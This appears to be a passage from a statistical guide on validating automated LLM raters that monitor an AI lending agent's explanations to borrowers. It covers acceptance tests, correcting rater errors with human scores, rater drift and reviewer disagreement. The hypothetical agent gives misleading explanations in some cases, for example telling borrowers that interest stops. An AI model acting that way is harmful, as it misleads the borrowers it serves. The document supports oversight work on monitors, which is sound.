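The lender should decide what result is good enough before it sees any scores. Otherwise, someone who wants to use the rater can see two missed violations in 300 and conclude that two is acceptable.

Auditors follow this order when they test a company's financial controls. Under *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard of the PCAOB, the US body that oversees auditors of public companies, the auditor first sets a *tolerable rate*, the highest failure rate they would accept. The auditor also decides how much risk to take of wrongly concluding that the control works. In the standard's example, the tolerable rate is 5% and the sample has 60 items. With no failures, the auditor may accept the control. Two or more failures may be too many. Both conclusions are matters of professional judgement. By the same arithmetic as above, a control that failed exactly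 5% of the time would produce a sample of 60 with no failures only 4.6% of the time.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats a similar decision as a statistical test for language models. They assume that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit, and certify the model only if the data make that implausible. This limits the chance of certifying an unsafe model to a level chosen in advance, such as 5%. Rejecting a safe model becomes less likely as the sample grows. They test the model's failure rate, using human scores to correct for the rater's errors, but the lender can apply the same logic to the rater itself.

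For its rule on adequate explanations, the lender might write down the following test:

1. *Limit.* At most 1% of the cases that the rater passes may be violations. In a month like the one above, that would be about 95 borrowers, so the manager who approves the limit should see that number.
2. *Confidence.* A rater whose true rate is at the limit may have no more than a 5% chance of passing the test.
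3. *Pass mark.* Reviewers score 300 random passed cases blind and find no violations.
4. *Unscorable cases.* If the file lacks the evidence to score a case, the case counts as a missed violation. *AS 2315* similarly tells auditors ordinarily to treat items they cannot test as failures.
5. *Sensitivity.* The rater must also catch an estimated 75% of all violations, based on the samples of passed and flagged cases together.
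6. *Failure.* If the rater fails, reviewers continue to score every explanation.

The sensitivity requirement matters because whether a rater meets the first limit depends partly on how often the agent breaks the rule. If the agent breaks it in 2% of cases, a rater could miss nearly half of the violations and still meet the 1% limit. If the agent improved and broke the rule in only 0.8% of its explanations, even a rater that never flagged anything would meet the limit.

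A pass mark of zero errors is simple and has been used for some time. In e-Discovery Team's *An Elusive Dialogue on Legal Search* (2012), a lawyer describes deciding in advance to apply an "accept-on-zero" test to a sample of excluded documents, but only for highly relevant documents, not every relevant one. A lender could similarly allow no serious misstatements, such as telling a borrower that interest has stopped, but set a looser limit for minor omissions.

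A test that allows no missed violations often fails good raters. The lender's rater has a true rate of 0.42%, well below the 1% limit, but it would pass the 300-case part of the test only 28% of the time. It would pass about 73% of the time if the sample were 1,050 cases with up to five missed violations allowed. That larger sample gives the same protection against a bad rater but requires 750 more human scores.

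If the rater fails, the lender can study the missed violations and change the rater's prompt, but it then has to test the new version on a fresh sample. Retesting the same rater on new samples makes it more likely to pass by chance. A rater exactly at the 1% limit has a 4.9% chance of passing once, but about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The lender should therefore record every attempt, including failures. If the rater has already been settling cases, the lender may also need to review them, just as an auditor whose sample fails has to reconsider the rest of the audit.

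### A validation with 96% agreement

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) illustrates what a high agreement figure can and cannot establish. It covers data-analysis agents whose tools sometimes return plausible but wrong results, such as a revenue figure attached to the wrong shop. To check whether an agent still reached the right answer, a fixed parser extracts the answer from the agent's text and compares it with a known one. The parser is not a language model, but its validation follows the same steps as an automated rater's.

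After freezing the scorer, Tao and Yin gave 200 trajectories (complete records of an agent's run) to two annotators, who could not see the scorer's verdicts. The annotators worked separately and agreed on all 200. The scorer's verdicts matched theirs on 192, or 96%. It marked 176 runs as successful, all correctly, for a precision of 1.000. The annotators marked 184 as successful, so the scorer's recall was 176 / 184 = 0.957.

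These figures treat success as the positive result, whereas the lender's table treats a violation as positive. In the lender's terms, the scorer caught all 16 failures and wrongly flagged eight successes. With only 16 failures, the upper 95% bound on its miss rate is still about 17%. That bound is optimistic because it assumes the failures are independent, and the 200 runs came from only 20 tasks. A scorer that marked every run as successful would have reached 92% agreement.

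Another of the scorer's labels recorded whether the agent had noticed a problem in the data. On the 77 runs in which the agent had received a corrupted result, the scorer agreed with people 98.7% of the time, but its recall was zero because it missed the only run in which people found that the agent had noticed a problem.

The scorer's history also supports testing on fresh cases. In an earlier audit of 240 runs, the original version missed 64 of the 193 answers that people judged correct, a recall of 0.668. Tao and Yin used those cases to repair it, and it then agreed with people on 238 of the 240 runs. They state that this figure is not independent evidence, and the 200 new runs were the proper test of the repaired version.

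The 20 tasks used small synthetic tables and had definite answers. They were new but of the same general types as the development tasks. The result is good evidence that the scorer can read answers to such questions. Tao and Yin say they did not test whether their findings apply to production work or naturally occurring tool errors. The validation is even weaker evidence about a rule such as "explain adequately", which has no answer key. Two people who agree on all 200 cases are probably answering a much clearer question than the one the lender's reviewers face.

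### Separate results for each rule and customer group

Six of the scorer's eight errors involved one method for making agents check their work, one of four in the main comparison. On that method's runs with corrupted tools, the scorer reported 80% success and the annotators 100%. Anyone who relied on the scorer would have ranked the method too low, even though it agreed with the annotators 96% of the time overall.

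A rater's accuracy can similarly vary across rules. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) tested a rater on 855 pairs of runs by agents that remember earlier conversations. For breaches of confidentiality, the rater caught 61 of 62 violations but also made 95 false flags, so its precision was 39%. For inappropriate content or conduct, it made only three false flags but missed four of 16 violations. A clinical study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), used seven criteria to judge chatbot answers to people showing signs of psychosis. The three raters had overall kappas of 0.56 to 0.75 against the human consensus, but their kappas on individual criteria ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

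The lender therefore needs a separate error table for each of its two judgement rules, because a combined figure would not show whether the rater is better at one than the other. If the rater is good at spotting poor explanations but bad at spotting pressure on vulnerable customers, the lender can automate checks on the first rule and keep reviewers on the second.

Sensitivity can also differ between groups of customers. Suppose that 30 of the month's 200 violations affected borrowers writing in a second language, and that the rater caught 12 of those 30 and 148 of the other 170. Its sensitivity would be 40% for the first group and 87% for the second, while the overall figure would still be 80%.

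Such gaps can occur between languages. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the automated rater's labels differed from human labels by more than 5% in six of ten languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that automated raters usually agreed with people over 85% of the time, but notably less in Igbo. The review *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study with a similar drop for Bengali and Odia. These studies tested tasks other than loan explanations, so the lender can use them to help choose which groups to check, but not to estimate the size of its own gap.

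Trying to correct the rater's results for one demographic group can also make them worse for another. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) examined prompts that ask the rater to judge as a member of a particular group would. The average effect was small for models trained to follow instructions, because their judgements moved closer to those of some groups and further from those of others.

Each group needs enough cases of its own, because the rule of three applies to subgroups too. A sample of 300 clean cases gives a bound of 1% only for the population as a whole. If 5% of customers write in a second language, a simple random sample of 300 would include about 15 of them. Even if the rater missed nothing in those 15 cases, up to 18% of that group's passed cases could be violations. The lender can make the group a stratum and sample it more heavily, or state that it doesn't know how well the rater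 works for those customers.

### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the rater, rule and kind of caseload tested, so a change to any of them requires a new test.

The most obvious reason to measure the rater's errors again is a change of its model, even when the supplier describes the new version as an upgrade. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) repeated a switch from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 in a system that selected the top 30% of research proposals, without changing the prompt or the threshold. The switch changed 59% of the selection, and the new version gave 93% of proposals the same score. The software kept returning scores, so nothing would have alerted its operators. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared successive sizes of one model family and successive releases of another. Only the move from the smallest Qwen3 model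 to the next size gave a robust improvement.

A new prompt can have a similar effect even when the model stays the same. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates this kind of silent change by asking the same rater to be "exacting" and "skeptical". An edit meant only to shorten the rater's reasons might also change its verdicts, so the lender should not exempt small edits.

The rater can get worse even if nobody changes it. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term *judge drift* for a loss of agreement with people that may come from new user behaviour, new policies or a different mix of cases. A new version of the lender's agent could also cause drift if it writes in a style new to the rater.

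US bank regulators give similar advice about traditional statistical models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that validation generally comes before first use, and that monitoring should consider changes in products, clients, data and market conditions. The guidance is not enforceable and explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI, so a bank cannot cite it as a standard for an automated rater, but its list of changes is still a sensible starting point for deciding what to monitor.

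How much work a new test takes depends on the change:

| Change | What the lender can reuse | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Rater's model, prompt or settings | Earlier human scores, unless developers used them to adjust the new version | Run the new version on those cases, then on a fresh blind sample |
| Rule or rubric | The case files, but not the scores | Have reviewers score the cases again under the new wording |
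| Products, customers or the agent itself | Little, because the old cases may not resemble the new ones | Draw and score a fresh blind sample |

The lender can detect unannounced changes to the rater by running it every week on a set of old cases with known verdicts, which takes none of the reviewers' time. If the rater's verdicts shift by more than they normally vary between runs, the rater has probably changed. If they stay the same while the share of live cases flagged rises from 4.5% to 7%, the agent or the customers are more likely to have changed. Old cases can't show how the rater handles new kinds of case, so the lender should also repeat the blind test regularly, perhaps every quarter, even when nothing seems to have changed.

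## How many human scores are needed

The number of human scores the lender needs depends on whether it wants to test the rater, mainly to learn how many violations the rater misses, or to estimate how often the agent breaks the rule, perhaps for a report to its board. Human scores can serve both purposes, but a sample that is efficient for one may be wasteful for the other.

### Testing the rater or measuring the agent

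In the lender's hypothetical month, 200 of the agent's 10,000 explanations broke the rule, and the rater caught 160 of them while raising 294 false flags. To estimate the agent's violation rate, the lender doesn't need a rater at all. Reviewers can score 800 random cases and report the share that are violations. The standard error, a measure of how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth, is

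√(0.02 × 0.98 × (1/800 − 1/10,000)) ≈ 0.475 percentage points.

The 1/10,000 accounts for reviewers having read 8% of the month's cases. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate, so the lender would report a rate of around 2%, plus or minus 0.9 percentage points.

Those 800 cases are much less informative about the rater. They contain about 16 violations, of which the rater would have caught about 13. An estimate of sensitivity based on 16 violations has a standard error of about 10 points, so the lender could hardly tell a rater that catches 65% of violations from one that catches 95%. Testing the rater takes many more passed cases, because the missed violations are among them.

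### Using human scores to correct the rater

Firms often use human scores only to show that an LLM rater agrees with people, and then rely on the rater alone. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) argues that this wastes the human scores and gives no formal basis for choosing how many to collect. She proposes that the rater first score every case. People then score a random subset, and their scores are used to correct the rater's average.

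Count a violation as 1 and a compliant case as 0. For each case *i*, let *m* be the human score predicted from the rater's verdict, *h* the actual human score, and π the probability that the case was chosen for review. Let *r* be 1 if a person reviewed the case and 0 if not. For an average, Kim's estimator comes to

estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ [*m*ᵢ + (*r*ᵢ/πᵢ) × (*h*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)],

where the sum runs over all *N* cases. An unreviewed case contributes only its predicted score. A reviewed case also contributes the rater's error, multiplied by 1/π so that it stands in for similar cases that nobody read. If every case has the same chance of review, this is close to

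estimate = rater's average + average of (human score − machine score) in the sample.

Suppose the lender uses the rater's verdicts directly as predictions, and the rater flags 4.54% of cases. If reviewers score 800 random cases and find 3 missed violations and 23 false flags, the correction is (3 − 23)/800 = −2.5 points, and the estimated violation rate is 2.04%.

Because the review probabilities are known, the estimate is unbiased even if the rater is poor. Over repeated draws, *r*/π averages 1 for every case, so each case contributes *m* + (*h* − *m*) = *h* on average, whatever the rater predicted. A poor rater makes the corrections larger and more variable, which widens the interval. This holds only if every case has some chance of review, so it fails if reviewers read only escalated cases.

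Survey statisticians have long used this kind of correction. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extended it from averages to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients, and gave the approach its current name. The paper calls the correction the *rectifier* and notes that its estimator for averages is the "difference estimator" from survey sampling. The method also assumes that the predictions were not fitted to the human scores being analysed. If they were, the errors look smaller than they are and the intervals are too narrow, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns. The correction, like the acceptance test, therefore needs cases that were not used to adjust the rater's prompt.

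Validity doesn't guarantee that the rater helps. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) expresses the variance of the correction in terms of sensitivity and specificity. For the lender, the variance per reviewed case is

0.98 × 0.03 + 0.02 × 0.20 − 0.0254² ≈ 0.0328,

where 0.0254 is the gap between the flag rate and the true violation rate. The variance of the human scores alone is only 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. Using the rater's verdicts at full strength would therefore raise the standard error from 0.475 to 0.61 points. The rater raises more false flags than there are violations, so correcting it adds more noise than its verdicts remove.

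*PPI++* (2023) solves this by multiplying the machine scores by a weight, λ, chosen from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the machine scores and a weight of 1 uses them in full. The lender's best weight is about 0.35, because a flagged case is about 35 percentage points more likely to be a violation than a passed one.

### The sample-size formula

Kim's formula starts from the number of human scores that would give the lender the precision it wants if it had no rater. Call this number *n*\*. The formula also needs *R*², the share of the variation in human scores that the rater's scores explain, which is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual human scores. If every case has the same chance of review, π, Kim's variance equation reduces to

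1/*n*\* = (1/*N*) × [1 + ((1 − π)/π) × (1 − *R*²)].

The 1 in the square brackets represents the uncertainty that would remain if people scored all *N* cases. The rest is the penalty for having only machine scores for most of them, and it shrinks as *R*² rises or people review more cases. Since the number of reviews, *n*, is π × *N*, rearranging gives

*n* = *N* × (1 − *R*²) / (*N*/*n*\* − *R*²).

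In Kim's example, an investigator wants precision worth 200 human scores, has an *R*² of 0.70 and can obtain 2,000 machine scores. The formula gives

*n* = 2,000 × 0.30 / (10 − 0.70) ≈ 64.5,

so 65 human scores are enough. If the investigator can afford 100 human scores, 400 machine scores will do, since the formula then requires only 93.

As the number of machine scores *N* grows, the number of human scores needed *n* falls toward a floor of *n*\* × (1 − *R*²), which is 200 × 0.30 = 60 in the example. With a weak rater, a few machine scores bring *n* close to its floor, so adding more helps little. With a target of 100 and an *R*² of 0.1, doubling the machine scores from 200 to 400 reduces the human scores needed from 95 to 92. With an *R*² of 0.8, the same doubling reduces them from 33 to 25.

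The formula fits a test on real agent records well. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) presents GLIDE, a software library for these methods, and tests it on 568 conversations between users and agents that experts had labelled safe or risky. The rater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, called about 65.5% of them risky, but the true rate was 52.5%. Its correlation with the experts was 0.59, so *R*² was about 0.35. With 100 expert labels, Kim's formula predicts the precision of about 140 expert labels, and GLIDE achieved that of about 143 using a tuned weight. Using the rater's labels alone gave a much narrower interval, but it was centred on the wrong rate and almost never contained the true one.

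### What the rater saves the lender

For two yes-or-no scores, *R*² follows directly from the four counts in the error table:

*R*² = (160 × 9,506 − 294 × 40)² / (200 × 9,800 × 454 × 9,546) ≈ 0.27.

This *R*² is low even though the rater agrees with people on 96.7% of cases. Most of that agreement comes from compliant cases, while *R*² depends on how well the rater's verdicts separate violations from the rest.

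To match the precision of 800 random human scores, the lender would need

10,000 × 0.73 / (12.5 − 0.27) ≈ 600.

The rater therefore saves about 200 reviews. Even with unlimited machine scores, the lender would still need about 585 reviews, 27% fewer than without the rater. If the lender still scores 800 random cases, the correction at its best weight reduces the standard error to 0.475 × √0.73 ≈ 0.41 points.

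*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a practical guide, recommends discarding the machine scores or improving the rater if the squared correlation is below 0.2. The lender's rater barely meets this threshold. The guide also recommends at least 30 human scores per condition, but 30 is far too few when violations are rare. At a 2% violation rate, a random sample of 30 cases contains no violations more than half the time.

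### Scoring flagged cases more often

The lender can save much more by giving flagged cases a higher chance of review. About 35% of flagged cases are violations, so it is hard to predict what a reviewer will find in any one of them. Only 0.42% of passed cases are violations, so nearly every review of a passed case finds no violation. A simple random sample of 800 cases would include only about 36 flagged ones.

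Suppose reviewers instead score 200 of the 454 flagged cases and 600 of the 9,546 passed ones. They might find 70 violations among the flagged cases and 3 among the passed ones. The raw share, 73/800 or 9.1%, is far too high because the sample contains too many flagged cases. The lender has to weight each stratum by its share of the month's cases:

0.0454 × 70/200 + 0.9546 × 3/600 ≈ 1.59% + 0.48% = 2.07%.

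To find the standard error, the lender calculates each stratum's variance, using its true violation rate, and adds the two:

- Flagged: 0.0454² × 0.352 × 0.648 × (1/200 − 1/454) ≈ 0.0000013.
- Passed: 0.9546² × 0.0042 × 0.9958 × (1/600 − 1/9,546) ≈ 0.0000059.

The square root of the sum is about 0.0027, or 0.27 percentage points. The table compares this with the other ways of using 800 reviews.

| How the lender uses 800 reviews | Standard error (percentage points) | Simple random reviews needed for the same precision |
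|---|---|---|
| Random sample, human scores only | 0.475 | 800 |
| Random sample, corrected with verdicts at full weight | 0.614 | About 490 |
| Random sample, corrected at the best weight | 0.406 | About 1,060 |
| 200 flagged and 600 passed, weighted | 0.269 | About 2,130 |

The split of 200 flagged and 600 passed cases is close to the best possible. The standard rule, *Neyman allocation*, makes each stratum's share of the reviews proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its scores. For the lender, that gives 208 flagged and 592 passed cases. *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes* (Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix, 2026) derives a similar rule for estimates that also include the machine correction. It assigns more human scores to strata where the machine's errors vary more.

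Kim also allows different sampling rates, but her savings are smaller. They reach 12.9% when *R*² is 0.8 in one stratum and 0.1 in the other, and barely 2% when it is 0.6 and 0.3. Her formula assumes that human scores vary equally in both strata, so it includes only the benefit of having people score more cases where the rater predicts badly. In the lender's data, the variance of human scores is about 55 times higher among flagged cases, and most of the gain comes from that difference.

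Once the lender has stratified cases by verdict, the machine correction adds nothing, because every case in a stratum has the same machine score. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, found that the correction added little after stratification even with more detailed scores. They used human judgements of chatbot answers and of whether 19 question-answering systems had supported their answers with evidence, and divided the cases into ten bands by machine score. The best possible linear correction then reduced the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) by only another 1% to 5%.

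Unequal sampling can also increase the error. In the same study, setting sampling rates from the rater's own uncertainty reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems and increased it for six, with changes ranging from a 49.5% reduction to a 71.7% increase. In the worst case, the rater's uncertainty was close to zero for answers in its top band, so the method cut that band from 25 human scores to five, although people had rejected 23% of those answers.

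The lender's plan carries less of this risk because passed cases still receive 600 of the 800 reviews. If 5% of passed cases were violations, the standard error would be about 0.83 points, compared with 0.80 if the lender had sampled both strata at the same rate.

However, oversampling flagged cases does not improve the estimate of the rater's sensitivity. The standard error is still about 10 points, because the 600 passed cases contain only two or three missed violations. Reviewers would need to score about 1,940 passed cases to reduce it to 5 points, even if they also scored every flagged case. A lender with 800 reviews can therefore measure its agent fairly well but can only roughly estimate what share of violations its rater catches.

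The rater's confidence could help find the missed violations. Suppose 25 of the 40 were among the 1,000 passed cases with the lowest confidence. Treating those cases as a third stratum and reallocating the 800 reviews would reduce the standard error of the violation rate to about 0.23 points. The confidence scores don't have to be accurate for this to work. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, they only determine each case's stratum, and random sampling within each stratum keeps the estimate valid.

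### Stratified validation of search raters

Merlo, Marchesin and colleagues tested stratifying samples by a rater's own verdicts in *Reducing Human Effort to Validate LLM Relevance Judgements via Stratified Sampling* (European Conference on Information Retrieval, 2026). The raters were three language models that graded how relevant documents were to search queries. The researchers used three public collections that people had already graded and simulated revealing the human grades one at a time. They stopped once the 95% margin of error on the average difference between human and machine grades was 0.05 or less.

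With simple random sampling, this took about 450 to 1,530 human grades. Stratifying by the model's assigned grade reduced the number by 12% to 76%, depending on the model and collection. Adding the model's probability for its grade to the strata raised the largest reduction to 86%, from 824 human grades to 115. That was the best result among many combinations, and the reductions varied more when the strata included the probability. The researchers consider stratifying by the assigned grade alone the most stable choice.

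Stratification sometimes increased the number of human grades needed to estimate kappa. On one collection, the number for one model rose from 1,298 to 1,782 with three strata and to 3,025 with two. For another model, whose true kappa was 0.211, the stratified estimates averaged only 0.130 to 0.148. The researchers attribute this to lopsided strata, because the models had marked over 85% of the documents in that collection as irrelevant. The lender's strata are even more lopsided, with 95% of cases passed, so a stratified sample chosen to measure the violation rate may give a poor estimate of kappa.

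### When the calculated sample is too small

The calculations above use the true counts, which the lender doesn't have. Kim suggests estimating *R*² from a pilot study and warns that the main sample will be too small if the pilot overstates it. This is likely when violations are rare. A pilot of 200 random cases would contain about four violations and six false flags. If the rater caught all four violations, the pilot's *R*² would be 0.39, but if it caught two, *R*² would be 0.11. If the lender planned with 0.39, it would score about 500 cases and expect the precision of 800 human scores, but get that of about 680. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low *R*² or checking a range of values.

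A pilot can also make the intervals unreliable if the lender uses it to set sampling rates and then pools its scores with the rest. When Liu and colleagues did this, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so only 75% to 91% of the time for the 19 question-answering systems. The pilot scores had affected both how many more cases people scored in each band and how much weight the pilot scores themselves received. The lender can avoid this by setting its rates from an earlier month's scores.

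Standard intervals can also fail when reviewers find very few missed violations. Martinon and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb of at least 50 human scores per stratum, and the lender has 600 for the passed cases. Even so, the chance that none of those 600 is a violation is about 7%. The usual formula would then assign the passed stratum no uncertainty and give an interval of about 1.4% to 1.8%, which excludes the true rate of 2%. The lender should then use the rule of three for the passed cases.

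Repeatedly checking the results makes this worse. Merlo and colleagues recalculated their interval after every human grade and stopped when it was narrow enough. With that rule, grading tends to stop when the sample happens to look unusually uniform. If the lender applied it to passed cases and the first ten were all compliant, the calculated margin of error would be zero and grading would stop. The lender should choose the sample size in advance or use a statistical method designed for continuous checking, which GLIDE doesn't yet include. Monthly tests for a change in the agent's violation rate have the same problem as retesting a rater. If each test has a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%.

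Human scores from one month can't safely correct the rater in another. Suppose a change to the rater's prompt raises its flag rate from 4.5% to 7% while the agent's true violation rate stays at 2%. The old correction of −2.5 points would give an estimate of 4.5%, more than double the true rate. A fresh random sample would show that the correction should now be −5 points. GLIDE likewise assumes that the scored and unscored cases come from the same population.

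All these methods treat the human score as correct. Kim acknowledges that her approach doesn't deal with unreliable or inconsistent reviewers. If reviewers routinely miss one kind of misleading explanation, the correction moves the estimate towards their wrong scores, and a larger sample makes the lender more confident in the wrong estimate.

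## How accurate the human scores are

Reviewers often disagree, and when one passes a case that another fails, at least one of the scores is questionable. The main causes are carelessness, an unclear rubric, and a rule that allows more than one reasonable reading. Each needs a different remedy, so the lender should find the cause before paying for more scores.

### Why reviewers disagree

Suppose two of the lender's reviewers disagree about three explanations. In one, the agent wrongly told the borrower that interest stops during the plan, and one reviewer skimmed past the sentence. She changes her score as soon as a colleague points it out.

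Another explanation covered the effect on the borrower's credit record only in an attached leaflet. The rubric has no rule about attachments, so one reviewer counted the leaflet and the other didn't.

In the last case, the agent described every consequence correctly, and the borrower replied only "ok". One reviewer thinks the agent should have checked that he understood, while the other thinks that would have been condescending. Both have read the whole file and can defend their scores from the wording of the rule.

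| Reason | What happens when both reviewers reread the case | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One of them sees the mistake and changes the score | A second reader, smaller steps, shorter sessions |
| Unclear rubric | Each applies a different unwritten convention | A written decision rule from whoever owns the policy |
| More than one reasonable reading | Both keep their scores and can see the other's point | A record of every defensible verdict, or a policy decision to allow only one |

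Adding reviewers helps most when errors come from carelessness, because two people are less likely than one to miss the same sentence. If the rubric is unclear, adding reviewers only shows which scoring convention is more common among the staff. If the rule itself allows two readings, adding reviewers shows how opinion is divided, but a majority vote can't correct the scores because neither reading is a mistake.

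To find out why two reviewers disagree, the lender can lock their original scores and then return the disputed cases to both, with each other's written reasons. It can also put some old cases back into a reviewer's queue a month later. A reviewer who contradicts her own earlier score was probably careless or found the case close. If two reviewers who disagreed each repeat their earlier score, they probably read the rule differently.

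### Written decision rules

Filling gaps in a rubric can raise agreement quickly. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) studied the files in which programmers give coding agents standing instructions about a project. Some of these files state which parts of the software may use which others. The researchers wrote a program to test whether the code obeyed each of these rules. Two labellers then took 40 rules for which the program had found no breaches and looked for any it had missed.

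At first, the two labellers agreed on 78% of the 40 rules, with a kappa of 0.39. Their disagreements came from situations that the written guidance didn't cover, such as a dependency that appears only in a build file. The researchers added decision rules for these situations and had them label the same 40 rules again. Agreement rose to 95% and kappa to 0.72.

However, both labellers were the same language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with two different prompts. The result is therefore only indirect evidence about human reviewers. The second round also reused the cases that had prompted the new decision rules, so it doesn't show how well those rules would work on other cases.

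Ghimire and Damian themselves raise a more basic objection, that two labellers built on one model are likely to share errors, so their agreement "shows consistency, not correctness". People can also agree on a wrong answer. Suppose the lender adds a decision rule that attachments count. Its reviewers will then agree to pass every explanation that mentions the credit record only in the attached leaflet. If few borrowers open the leaflet, the reviewers will be agreeing on the wrong answer. Similarly, Rhodes found that longer instructions made language models agree more often about which predicates need judgement, but much of the new agreement was wrong.

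In the study of coding rules, one researcher set every final label, and an outside reviewer checked some of them. The reviewer accepted 39 of the 40 labels for the intact rules (kappa 0.89). But the reviewer could see each label while checking it, and according to the paper, two independent labellings might agree less.

The outside reviewer also checked 40 of the structured versions of the rules that the program used and rejected six. Five of those rejections happened because the review sheet left out a field that explained the entry. Before blaming a reviewer or a rubric for a disagreement, the lender should check that both reviewers had the information they needed.

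### Agreement depends on the question

People agree on some questions much more easily than on others, even within one subject. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had three communication experts, a larger group of crowdworkers and three language models score 200 conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. The scores covered 21 dimensions from four frameworks. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises small differences between ratings less than large ones.

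Kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. Kappa between one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the experts' median score ranged from 0.17 to 0.86, with a median of 0.60. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because the median of three experts' scores varies less than a single expert's score. Northwestern University's announcement of the study's journal publication, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), says the models judged almost as well as the experts. That is a fair summary of the average, but a firm that uses a rater for one rule needs the kappa for that rule.

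Experts agreed well about conduct that is clearly visible in the text. The median kappa between experts was 0.69 on whether the supporter had asked questions to draw the other person out and 0.77 on whether the supporter had given practical advice. They agreed less about whether a response communicated an understanding of the other person's feelings (0.29). The model usually did well where the experts did, but its lowest kappa, 0.17, was on whether the supporter had dismissed the other person's emotions. The median kappa between experts on that question was 0.49, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the model's low score.

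The lender's rule against pressing vulnerable customers has the same difficulty. To answer "Did the agent press the customer?", reviewers have to infer how a message felt to the customer. They can answer a narrower question from the transcript: "Did the agent set or repeat a deadline after the customer mentioned a bereavement, illness or job loss?" This question doesn't cover the whole rule, but reviewers could answer it first and then judge the rest of the rule.

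Kumar and colleagues recommend comparing a rater's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with each other on the same question. If the lender's reviewers agree with each other on pressure at a kappa of only 0.3, a rater who agrees with them at 0.3 may be no worse than another reviewer. This does not show that the rater is good enough, because the rubric may be causing the low agreement. The experts in the study had little or no training in the frameworks, so trained reviewers might agree more.

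The study also gives a reason not to treat experts' agreement as accuracy. In one set of conversations, the people seeking support had rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six questions, the crowdworkers' scores matched those ratings better than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. The researchers point out that this may only be because crowdworkers and support-seekers both tend to give generous ratings. Still, a panel of compliance staff could likewise agree closely on what makes an explanation adequate and yet be poor judges of whether borrowers understood it, since only the borrowers can provide evidence of that.

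### Rules with more than one reasonable reading

A rubric that allows only one verdict hides cases where a reviewer would accept either "pass" or "fail". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this *rating indeterminacy* in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. They compare *forced choice* scoring, where the reviewer must select one verdict, with *response set* scoring, where the reviewer selects every reasonable verdict and can therefore answer "pass", "fail" or both.

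An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), sets out how a reviewer's considered opinion turns into a recorded score:

**O** = **F** (**E** **θ**).

**θ** gives the shares of reviewers who, after careful thought, would accept only a pass, only a fail, or both. **E** describes lapses of attention that make some reviewers give a different set of acceptable verdicts than they would on reflection. **F** describes how reviewers choose when they accept both verdicts but may record only one. **O** gives the resulting shares of recorded passes and fails.

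The recorded scores don't determine **θ**, even if nobody makes a mistake. Suppose 50% of reviewers would accept only a pass for some explanation, 10% only a fail, and 40% either. If those 40% choose "pass" three times in four, the lender records 80% passes and 20% fails. It would record the same split if 80% of reviewers accepted only a pass and 20% only a fail. But half of the reviewers consider a fail reasonable in the first case, and only a fifth do in the second.

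Forcing reviewers to choose between pass and fail can make the worse rater look better, because people and models may settle their doubts in opposite directions. In an invented example, 80 of 100 cases have one right answer and 20 could reasonably go either way. Reviewers who must choose pass all 20 open cases. Rater A makes five mistakes on the clear cases and passes all the open ones, so it agrees with the reviewers on 95 cases. Rater B makes no mistakes on the clear cases but fails 15 of the open ones, so it agrees on only 85. If reviewers instead give response sets, which list every verdict they consider reasonable, A gives a reasonable verdict in 95 cases and B in all 100.

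Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect on 11 real rating tasks, using nine commercial language models as raters. Raters selected for their agreement with forced-choice scores sometimes performed worse than those selected with response sets, by 31% at most. The lender's loss would depend on how many of its cases are open and whether its raters and reviewers lean in opposite directions.

The earlier version also reports simulations relevant to how the lender should use its reviewers' time. Collecting three scores per case instead of one improved the choice of rater more than any other change tested. One score per case with an "either is reasonable" option worked about as well as three without it. Even when simulated reviewers carelessly departed from their considered answer 30% of the time, their mistakes affected the choice of rater less than forcing them to pick one answer did, because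 the same mistakes counted against every rater. The mistakes did more damage to estimates of how common a property was. In the simulations, all reviewers made mistakes at the same rate, which is unlikely in a real team.

Response sets, which let a reviewer mark both pass and fail as reasonable, have drawbacks for a firm that has to act. The lender must either send a borrower a corrected explanation or leave the original alone, and it can't decide from an answer of "both". It needs a policy, such as counting an explanation as a violation if at least half of the reviewers consider a fail reasonable. Accepting either verdict also hides how a rater treats open cases. A rater that passed them for confident writers and failed them for hesitant ones would be scored as fully accurate, so the lender should inspect those cases separately. Tired reviewers may be tempted to answer "both", so anyone who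 does should have to write down the reasons for each verdict.

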